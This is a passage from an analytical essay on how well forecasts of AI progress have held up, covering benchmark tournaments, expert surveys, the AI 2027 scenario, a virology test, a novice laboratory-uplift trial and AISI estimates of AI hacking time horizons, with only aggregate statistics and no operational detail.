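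*Shorter horizons* produce outcomes faster. Twelve one-month forecasts give twelve outcomes a year, while twelve one-year forecasts made a month apart largely cover the same events. Banks also test one-day forecasts, although their capital requirements cover longer periods. But good short-term forecasts don't guarantee good long-term ones. In the Freeciv games, the correlation between capability and the accuracy of the 90th percentile went from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest.

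*Many related questions* help most when different things drive their outcomes. A coding benchmark, a laboratory-skills study and a measure of how widely businesses use AI together provide more evidence about calibration than five coding benchmarks. Even in a varied set, the outcomes all depend on the overall speed of AI progress, so there will be fewer independent outcomes than questions.

A small sample can also shift an opinion without settling it. Suppose a forecaster's 95th percentiles are either correct or so low that outcomes exceed them 15% of the time. On ten independent questions, seeing no exceedances is about three times as likely if the percentiles are correct, and seeing two is nearly four times as likely if they are too low. Someone who initially considered the two possibilities equally likely would be about 75% confident that the percentiles are correct after no exceedances,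 and about 21% confident after two.

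## How often benchmark results fell outside the forecast ranges

Since 2019, several groups have forecast AI benchmark scores as ranges or full distributions, and some of these forecasts can now be checked against results. Most groups' records cover only a few outcomes. Scores also rose quickly on many tests at once during these years, so a single misjudgement about the speed of AI progress could cause several misses. Even so, these records are better evidence of how far to trust a stated range than a general impression that AI was overhyped or underestimated.

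### Mathematics and exam questions, 2021 to 2023

*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) checked forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley had commissioned in August 2021 through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool.

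For June 2022, the forecasters predicted scores of 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and 68%, both far into the upper tails of the forecasts. The other two benchmarks tested vision. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat slower at classifying pictures altered to fool the model. Neither vision result was near the centre of its forecast, but the forecasters had given both a reasonable probability.

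The MATH forecast missed because of a result published on the day the question closed. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%, when the previous best was about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the outcome would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. Few people could have predicted the date, but a forecast that gave a large jump more probability would have scored much better.

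Results fell outside the ranges partly because Hypermind's website limited how wide some distributions could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, commented on Steinhardt's post that without the limit there was perhaps a 40% chance that Lifland's own 90% interval would have contained the MMLU result. Lifland thought the MATH result would very likely have been above the 95th percentile anyway. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast of 2026 MATH scores from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record. The group used software without such a limit, and the June 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for four years later.

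The Hypermind forecasters' range for the best MATH score in 2025 was also too low. It ran from about 40% to 60%, but the best score had already reached 69.6% by June 2023.

Steinhardt then made personal forecasts for June 2023, which did much better. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of those forecasts and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus community gave similar forecasts. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information. Their MATH range contained the result, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. Steinhardt had publicly said their MMLU median was too low before they finished.

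Two good results could easily be luck, and the rules for which scores counted also affected the outcome. The paper that reached 69.6% on MATH also described a method that scored about ten points higher, but it used training data excluded under the forecasting question's rules. A looser rule would have put the outcome close to 80%, further up Steinhardt's distribution.

### Errors that cancel out

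A larger set of forecasts shows how an average can hide a bias. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined questions that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto calculated where each outcome fell in the community's forecast distribution. Over all 69 questions, the outcomes were spread about as evenly as they would be for an unbiased forecaster.

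The even spread came partly from errors in opposite directions. AI did better on benchmarks than the community expected, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than expected. Economic indicators, such as the stock-market value of technology companies, also tended to be slightly lower than forecast, but chance could explain that.

The benchmark questions deserve more weight in forecasting dangerous capabilities, because some of the other questions had little to do with what AI can do. Some were about the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. Others were about the number of new papers over six months, which may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field.

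The lower tails of the forecasts were also poorly calibrated. When an outcome fell below the community's median, it was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th percentile and the median. With calibrated forecasts, the second range would contain four times as many outcomes as the first. About 30% of the forecasts scored no better than one that spread its probability evenly over the whole permitted range. Most of these questions closed before GPT-4's release or soon after it, so they provide little evidence about forecasting since then.

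### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. Four of them were about MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a reading-comprehension test) and the year in which an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

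| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes these figures as the probabilities forecasters gave to the outcomes that AI achieved. Any exact score has almost no chance of occurring, so the figures are presumably the probabilities of a result at least that high or, for the olympiad, at least that early.

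On that reading, the table also shows where each outcome fell in the forecast distribution. The superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance of a MATH score at least as high as the actual one, which puts that score at about the 91st percentile of their forecast. An 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, so the superforecasters' 80% intervals would have contained only the QuALITY result. The experts' would have contained three of the four results, all but the olympiad. At 90%, the superforecasters' intervals would have contained three results and the experts' all four.

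The experts' ranges therefore look reasonable, although all four outcomes were above their medians. But these figures are for whole groups, and the four results aren't independent, because better language models probably caused all of them.

Some of the superforecasters' error seems to have come from missing recent news. In the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, which left little room for surprises. Steinhardt attributes the low figure to their failure to anticipate Minerva, which reached 50% at about the time those forecasts were due. The experts may simply have heard about it sooner. The superforecasters raised their numbers in the second stage.

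Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in some other technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. Widening every forecast toward faster progress would have made those errors worse.

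Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters didn't beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes, however, that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

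### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The best direct evidence is AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025, because it collected 80% intervals and the outcomes fell on both sides of the medians. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people took part, most of whom found the survey through social media or the organisation's newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were not typical of the public, or even of AI researchers.

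Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the outcomes and calculated how many of the intervals contained the result.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
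| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6%, revised from 66.3% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

The intervals contained the actual result 81% of the time for the five benchmarks and 77% of the time for all seven questions, both close to the intended 80%. This is encouraging but weak evidence of calibration, because there were only seven outcomes.

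Suppose 100 well-calibrated people have the same information and all give the same 80% interval. On any one question, either all 100 intervals contain the result or none do. Average coverage approaches 80% only over many questions. Coverage on one question depends on how much people disagree and where the result falls. So the 87.0% for SWE-bench Verified doesn't show that respondents' ranges were too wide, and the 57.7% for revenue doesn't by itself show that they were too narrow.

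Measuring a forecaster's calibration requires comparing that person's intervals with the results across questions, but Epoch AI reports coverage only by question. Even per-person data would include at most seven intervals for each forecaster. A calibrated forecaster with seven independent 80% intervals would still have a 21% chance of no misses and about a 3% chance of four or more.

The people who gave intervals also weren't a random sample. Intervals were optional, and only 35% to 39% of the people who answered each question gave a valid one. Those who did were probably more used to thinking about uncertainty than the rest.

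The OSWorld result of 85.8% needs particular caution. The later revision doubled the result's distance from the median forecast. Epoch AI's discussion of the intervals still uses the old result, so the coverage figure probably does too, and fewer intervals would contain the revised result. The benchmark's maintainers also altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web data.

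#### Where the medians went wrong

The FrontierMath median was nearly perfect partly by coincidence. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of about 25%, up from a previous best of 2%. The median forecast was about 30 percentage points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. These errors partly offset each other, so the overall median of 40% was closer to the result than either group's median.

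The median forecast for Cybench was the clearest underestimate among the benchmarks, falling 20 points below the result. Some respondents expected the tasks to stay hard and did not extend the trend in scores. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the survey form also listed the best score as 35% when the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Correcting that figure would probably have raised the forecasts, though perhaps not by the full 20 points. Even so, 70% of the intervals contained the result, so most of the people who gave a range had allowed for much faster progress than the median forecast.

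The revenue question had the same problem. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the correct total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Revenue then grew almost fivefold, to $30.4 billion. Many respondents expected it to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

The forecasts were too high, rather than too low, for SWE-bench Verified and public concern about technology. Respondents, who expected rapid AI progress, thought software scores would approach the benchmark's practical maximum. They also expected three times as many Americans to call technology the country's biggest problem as actually did.

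#### OpenAI's risk levels

The AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its published risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and 65% for the same change in model autonomy. Both changes happened. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the median respondent gave a 30% chance of a rise from medium to high, which Epoch AI counts as having happened too.

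The average Brier score of these three medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. But most of the error comes from the last question, whose answer is debatable. OpenAI replaced its risk framework in April 2025, and in mid-2025 the AI Digest expected the question to go unresolved because the new framework tracked biological risk differently. Epoch AI later judged that GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the original standard. Without that question, the average is 0.14, clearly better than guessing 50%.

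### How LEAP's ranges held up

LEAP collected quartiles on FrontierMath in its summer 2025 survey, so we can check more than the medians. The best score was 19% when the survey began, and Gemini 2.5 had reached 29% by August. The quartiles below are the median expert's, as reported by Murphy and colleagues. The end-of-2025 result is from Epoch AI. The later result, a best score of 94% by September 2026, is from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

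| Forecast date | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 23.3% | 31% | 41.3% | 40.7% |
| End of 2027 | 38% | 55% | 70% | At least 94% |
| End of 2030 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | At least 94% |

Judged by their medians alone, the experts did badly even in 2025. The result was 40.7%, but the middle half of their medians ran from 27.3% to 37.5%, so more than three-quarters of the experts had a median that was too low. Their ranges did better. Half of the experts had a 75th percentile of at least 41.3%, so the result was below the 75th percentile for slightly more than half of them. Very few could have had a 25th percentile above the result. The range from the 25th to the 75th percentile must therefore have contained the result for about half of the experts, which is roughly the share expected if such ranges are well calibrated.

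Nearly all the results that fell outside the forecast ranges were above them. For almost half of the experts, the score was higher than their 75th percentile, the value they had given it only a 25% chance of exceeding. Members of the public did worse, with a typical 75th percentile of 35%.

The forecasts for later dates have already failed more clearly. The question covers the highest score reached by each date, so later results can only raise the outcome for 2027. If we fit a beta curve to the typical expert's quartiles for 2027, as Murphy and colleagues do, a score of 94% or more has only a 1–2% chance. Models reached that score 15 months early. The exact chance depends on the shape of the curve, but the score is 24 points above the 75th percentile.

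The 94% result is already just above the typical expert's 75th percentile for 2030. The 2030 result will therefore exceed the 75th percentile of more than half of the experts, with over four years still to go. But including forecasts for these later dates in a general miss rate now would be unfair, because only fast progress can settle them early.

#### Hard coding problems and time horizons

LEAP panellists also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. In a survey from November and December 2025, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the median forecast for 2030 about five years early.

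The measurement is imprecise because, as a reader pointed out, the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. If those problems were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 12% to 62%. The earlier leaders had each solved one problem but had solved three between them, so AI's abilities improved less than the jump in the best score suggests. Todd gives a higher result of 53% by the end of 2025. Both figures are well above the expert median for 2026. The institute reports that a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, which shows that opinions varied widely but not how wide each person's own range was.

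The same limitation applies to time horizons. In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the experts' median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year was 3.4 hours, close to the superforecasters' 3.5 and the public's 3. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. If the horizon then doubled only every seven months, it would be nearly seven hours by the end of December.

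That would be about one doubling above the experts' median. Some experts' ranges could easily include it, especially since 80% horizons are hard to measure. The institute gives only the groups' medians for this question, so it is unclear how much the result would surprise individual forecasters.

### One forecaster's five predictions

Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and scored five personal forecasts in October 2026. By Todd's count, three outcomes fell inside the stated intervals, and the other two forecasts predicted much slower progress than occurred.

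| Quantity | Todd's forecast | Result by October 2026 | Todd's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% | Much too slow |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | Much too slow |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours (about 5 to 9) | More than 3 hours by April | Inside |
| Share of work tasks using AI, end of 2025 | About 4% was typical of the panel | 5.7% | Inside |
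| Revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Still growing | Inside, but perhaps too high |

Two of the three successes concern the end of 2026, so they could still become misses. The ranges probably weren't meant to contain the result every time. LEAP usually collects quartiles, which give a 50% interval. If Todd's ranges were 50% intervals, a calibrated forecaster answering five independent questions would miss at least two of them 81% of the time. With 80% intervals, that would still happen 26% of the time. The number of misses is unremarkable, so their size is more informative.

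The FrontierMath miss may be smaller than it appears, because the 32% forecast may have been for the start of 2026 rather than the end. LEAP asked about scores at the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031, but not at the end of 2026. Todd describes the 32% as more bullish than most, which fits the start of 2026, for which the expert median was 31%. If so, the forecast was about 9 points too low instead of 62, and Todd's interval might have contained the result.

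Todd's explanation of the errors is useful whichever date is right. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older trend, and Todd often forecast a value halfway between the two. Progress then followed the faster trend. A forecast that gave some probability to each trend would have allowed for this.

The count of five also leaves out a forecast that had no interval, Todd's 7% chance that AI would solve a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, by December 2027. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. The median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had been about 2054. According to Murphy and colleagues, LEAP's experts expected such a result sooner,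 with a median chance of 60% by 2040, but a quarter of them gave less than 30%.

### Predictions that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027* is an important exception to the pattern of underestimates. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published this scenario in April 2025 to describe how AI might develop through 2027, including a rapid rise to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In July 2026, with more data, they gave a preliminary estimate of 75%. At those rates, progress the scenario expected in a year would take 16 to 18 months.

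Software engineering scores fell furthest behind the scenario. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario. Its annualized revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are grouped. Averaging over categories gives a pace of 58% to 66%, while the median individual prediction was at 84%. Coding time horizons were growing slightly faster than in a typical run of the scenario's original model, but at only 66% of the pace of a curve that the scenario's creators had drawn by mistake. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, though they published their calculations and reached an unfavourable result.

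The scenario's creators made similar errors in the AI Digest survey. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that two of them did worst on RE-Bench and another did worst on SWE-bench Verified, in each case because they expected scores that were too high. Across all respondents, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

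*AI 2027* describes a single course of events without intervals, so its coverage can't be calculated. It was meant to show the course its forecasters thought most likely, which came earlier than their median. Readers who treated its dates as medians would therefore have expected progress too soon, even if the forecasters' underlying distributions were right.

*AI 2027* was still closer to events than many of the cautious forecasts. The median LEAP expert expected a score of 75% on FrontierMath to take until the end of 2030, a little over five years after the survey. Models passed that score within about 14 months of the survey, at least four times as fast. This is only one benchmark, and scores on it rose unusually fast, but the error is much larger than the one in *AI 2027*.

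### The records side by side

Averaging these records into a single miss rate would be a mistake because some count people and others count outcomes, several include the same benchmarks, and the LEAP and Todd results include forecasts whose dates haven't arrived. Comparing the direction of the misses is more useful. Most of the large benchmark misses were in the upper tail, which is a reason to widen that side of a forecast first. SWE-bench Verified and *AI 2027* are reasons to keep some room on the lower side as well. The table leaves out Cotra's January 2026 forecast, whose outcome is still uncertain.

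| Forecasts | Interval promised | Share inside | Direction of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind forecasters, June 2022 | 90% | At most 2 of 4 outcomes | Large misses both too low |
| Hypermind forecasters, June 2023 | Full distribution | 1 of 2 outcomes | Too low |
| Steinhardt's own forecasts, June 2023 | Full distribution | Both outcomes in the middle half | None |
| Metaculus tournament, 69 questions | Full distribution | Outcomes spread about evenly | Too low on benchmarks, too high on computing power and papers |
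| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | 80% | 1 of 4 outcomes | Too low |
| 2022 tournament, domain experts | 80% | 3 of 4 outcomes | Too low |
| 2025 survey, five benchmarks | 80% | 81% of 684 intervals | Median too low on Cybench and OSWorld, too high on SWE-bench Verified |
| 2025 survey, revenue | 80% | 58% of 111 intervals | Median too low |
| 2025 survey, public concern | 80% | 73% of 111 intervals | Median too high |
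| LEAP experts, FrontierMath at the end of 2025 | 50% | About half of the experts' intervals | Nearly all too low |
| Todd's five forecasts | Probably 50% | 3 of 5, including 2 still open | Too low |
| *AI 2027* | None | Not applicable | Mostly too high |

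## How forecasts of biological and cyber capabilities fared

Forecasts about biology and hacking have far fewer known outcomes than forecasts of general benchmarks. In biology, one set of forecasts underestimated AI and another overestimated it, as models matched expert virologists on a written test years earlier than expected but helped beginners in a laboratory much less than expected. For hacking, the public record is mostly trend lines without forecast ranges, so we have to judge whether a sensible range would have contained the results.

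### The virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about laboratory problems. Each describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio, the pandemic-prevention group that built the test, reports in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that it dropped any question non-experts could answer by searching the web. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities.

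According to TIME, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. Most respondents thought AI would not outperform the best of five teams of virologists on this test until after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 could already match a team of top virologists by April 2025. The model scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the individual virologists on questions in their own fields.

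The forecasters were mostly wrong about models that already existed, rather than about how fast AI would progress. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, beat the median virologist, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than about three-quarters of the virologists. SecureBio hadn't published these results when the survey took place. AI was therefore much closer to beating the best team than the forecasters knew, although that is harder than beating a typical individual.

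Widening the range by an ordinary amount would hardly have helped. If a forecaster in January 2025 had given a median wait of six years, using a lognormal curve with a log standard deviation of 1, the 10th percentile would have been 20 months and the chance of success within three months about 0.07%. Raising that chance to 10% would have required a log standard deviation of about 2.5, which would have put the 90th percentile at 144 years.

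The forecaster should have given a separate probability to the possibility that existing models could already do it. If that probability had been 15%, an 80% prediction interval would have started on the date of the forecast and contained the result, without an absurd upper end. So anyone who asks when AI will pass a test that nobody has given it should first ask how likely it is that AI would pass today.

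### From a test score to the risk of an epidemic

The same survey asked about the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that a test in early 2026 would show AI matching the top team of virologists.

These two numbers limit how likely an expert could have thought the assumption was. If *p* is the chance that AI would match the team by early 2026, and *r* is the risk of an epidemic if it didn't, then

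0.3% = *p* × 1.5% + (1 − *p*) × *r*

*p* could be at most 20%, even if *r* were zero, and would be 4% if *r* were 0.25%. The two medians may come from different people, but a low *p* is consistent with most respondents expecting the result after 2030. The 0.3% figure therefore depended partly on a capability forecast that soon proved wrong.

This doesn't mean the risk is now 1.5%. The median expert gave a lower figure, 1.25%, for a world in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, an ability much closer to actual harm than a score on a written test. The difference could be noise, but experts seem to have assumed that a model with such a score would also help greatly with practical work. The 1.25% estimate also fell to 0.4% if companies protected their models against jailbreaking and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

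A later survey by the institute didn't show the fivefold rise either. After o3's score was public, Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028, with the definition widened to include one that caused $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%. The respondents were not the same group, so this isn't a clean test of whether the original experts changed their minds as they had predicted. The forecasts also varied widely, from 0.005% at the 25th percentile to 1% at the 75th, a factor of 200.

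### The laboratory trial

The 77 forecasters' main task was to predict the result of an experiment by Active Site, a research nonprofit. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to language models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks, with minimal instructions, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The language models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without their usual safety classifiers.

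Four people with models and five people without them succeeded. The table compares these results with the median forecasts and the rates Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial.

| | Success without models | Success with models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
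| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The medians of the 30 biosecurity experts were between those of the other two groups. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, even though they knew the most about the work. With such small groups, the ranking could be partly luck.

None of the forecasters had to predict AI progress, because Active Site approached the institute in August 2025, the trial's last month, and the question was about models people were already using. As with the virology test, the forecasters misjudged what existing models could do.

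Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between the forecast and observed success rates. If the true success rate with models had been 27%, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. With the superforecasters' figure of 16%, the probability would have been about 1 in 280.

The ratio is another matter. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes every ratio in the table. The trial therefore gave strong evidence that forecasters were wrong about how many beginners would succeed, but only weak evidence that they were wrong about how much models help. Hong and colleagues also combined results across all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate on the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. On that estimate, the virologists were the worst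 at predicting the success rates and the best at predicting the ratio. (Dividing one group median by another is a rough way to get a group's expected ratio, since individuals may have paired their answers differently.)

Under the assumed success rates, about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect an effect 90% of the time. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If the planners had treated the success rate for participants without models as a distribution reaching down to 5%, they would have seen that the trial might be too small.

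### How wide a range would have contained the result

The published medians are enough to calculate how wide a forecaster's range had to be to include the 5.2% result, but not how many individual ranges included it. The next table shows the narrowest 80% interval that reaches the result, assuming the interval extends equally far on each side of the median in log-odds.

| Forecaster's median | Narrowest 80% interval containing 5.2% |
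|---|---|
| 16% (typical superforecaster) | 5% to 40% |
| 27% (typical respondent) | 5% to 71% |
| 40% (typical virologist) | 5% to 89% |

The superforecaster's interval is reasonable, but the virologist's is so wide that it is almost uninformative. A forecaster with a median of 40% would have done better to change the median than to widen the interval. They might have found a better median by asking how many untrained people finish comparable laboratory work in eight weeks.

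Forecasting the tasks separately might also have helped. If three tasks were independent and equally hard, a 27% chance of completing all three would require a 65% chance on each. In the group with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, but only 16% at assembling DNA and 18% at producing the virus. The first task was much easier than the planners had expected and the other two were harder, so a single forecast for "laboratory work" would have been too low for the first task and too high for the other two. Multiplying the three rates gives only 2%, less than half the share who actually completed all three, so people who succeeded at one task also tended to succeed at the others.

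### How forecasters revised their views

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. On the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's result best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

The forecasters also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models. For 2026, their median forecast of the success rate with models was 7%, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 6% to 7.5%. For 2030, the median was 11%, and the middle half ranged from 8% to 15%.

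The range for 2026 measures how closely people agreed, and would be far too narrow as a prediction interval. In a group of 77 people, only exactly five successes would give a result between 6% and 7.5%, and that would happen just 18% of the time even if the true rate were 7%. The original result of four successes is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1.4% to 13%, before allowing for any improvement in the models. Parry and colleagues found that seeing the result and one another's forecasts also brought people closer together on the risk of an outbreak. People can agree in this way because they are all relying on the same small sample.

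The forecasters did expect a different result to change their estimate of outbreak risk. If a future trial found that 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, their median would be 0.7%, lower than the 1.5% that the earlier group of experts had linked to a virology test score.

There will be few such results. According to a co-author's post for METR (2026), the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The post proposes running trials about twice a year. At that rate, it would take nearly 15 years to collect the 29 outcomes needed to test a 90th percentile.

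### Knowing the answer and doing the work

The test and the trial measured different things, even though both concerned virology. SecureBio's test deliberately leaves out general methods of molecular and cell biology, which made up much of the trial. Virologists also wrote the test's questions in technical language and included all the relevant facts, whereas a beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it and judge whether the model's advice is good.

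Participants with models requested materials for the assembly task sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Trial records suggest this was because the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants with models became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

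Another possible explanation is that participants used the models poorly. Forty percent of those who had models never uploaded an image, though images can be useful for troubleshooting. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on computer-based biology problems and found that models helped them greatly, but that models working alone often did even better. This suggests that beginners don't make full use of a model even when the task involves no physical work. In the Active Site trial, however, people who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells, so more practice might not have helped much.

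The trial is a poor guide to the worst case. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools make fewer errors with DNA sequences, and that people will get better at using models. The METR post adds that other developers could take months to build tools that make a model more useful. In other ways the trial was easier than reality, since participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the DNA task was simplified. Epoch AI makes a related criticism of AI companies' own biology tests, which arguably miss the physical obstacles that make sceptics doubt language models could enable bioweapons.

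The trial does show that models can help with intermediate steps even when few people finish. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the group with models did better on 16 of 17 steps. Because every step has to work, completed attempts could rise quickly from a low base if future models remove the remaining obstacles. A forecast of practical success therefore needs to extend further below its median than test scores would suggest, but it still needs to allow for much higher outcomes.

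### A hacking trend that kept changing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates the length of the longest hacking task a model can complete with 80% reliability, called its time horizon. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

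An eight-month doubling time means growth by a factor of 2.8 in a year, while a 4.7-month doubling time means a factor of 5.9. AISI checked the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That shows no single model was responsible for the trend, but someone who used that range to forecast growth would have expected a factor of 5.3 to 7.6 over a year. The estimated doubling time had changed by much more than the width of that range between November and February, and the next two models were even further off the trend. AISI warned that its curve was not a prediction.

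AISI can't say precisely how far the new models exceeded the trend. Only six of the tasks in its set take an expert eight hours or more, and few of those have measured human times. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too after AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

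AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. Mythos Preview completed one 32-step range in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. These networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, so its success is weaker evidence that it could attack well-protected organisations.

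A forecast about "Mythos Preview" could also have been right or wrong depending on which checkpoint (a version saved during development) the question referred to. AISI had tested an earlier checkpoint that did not complete both ranges.

### Whether a range would have contained Mythos

Epoch AI measured the jump by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Most of these test *exploit development*, turning a known flaw into a working attack. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

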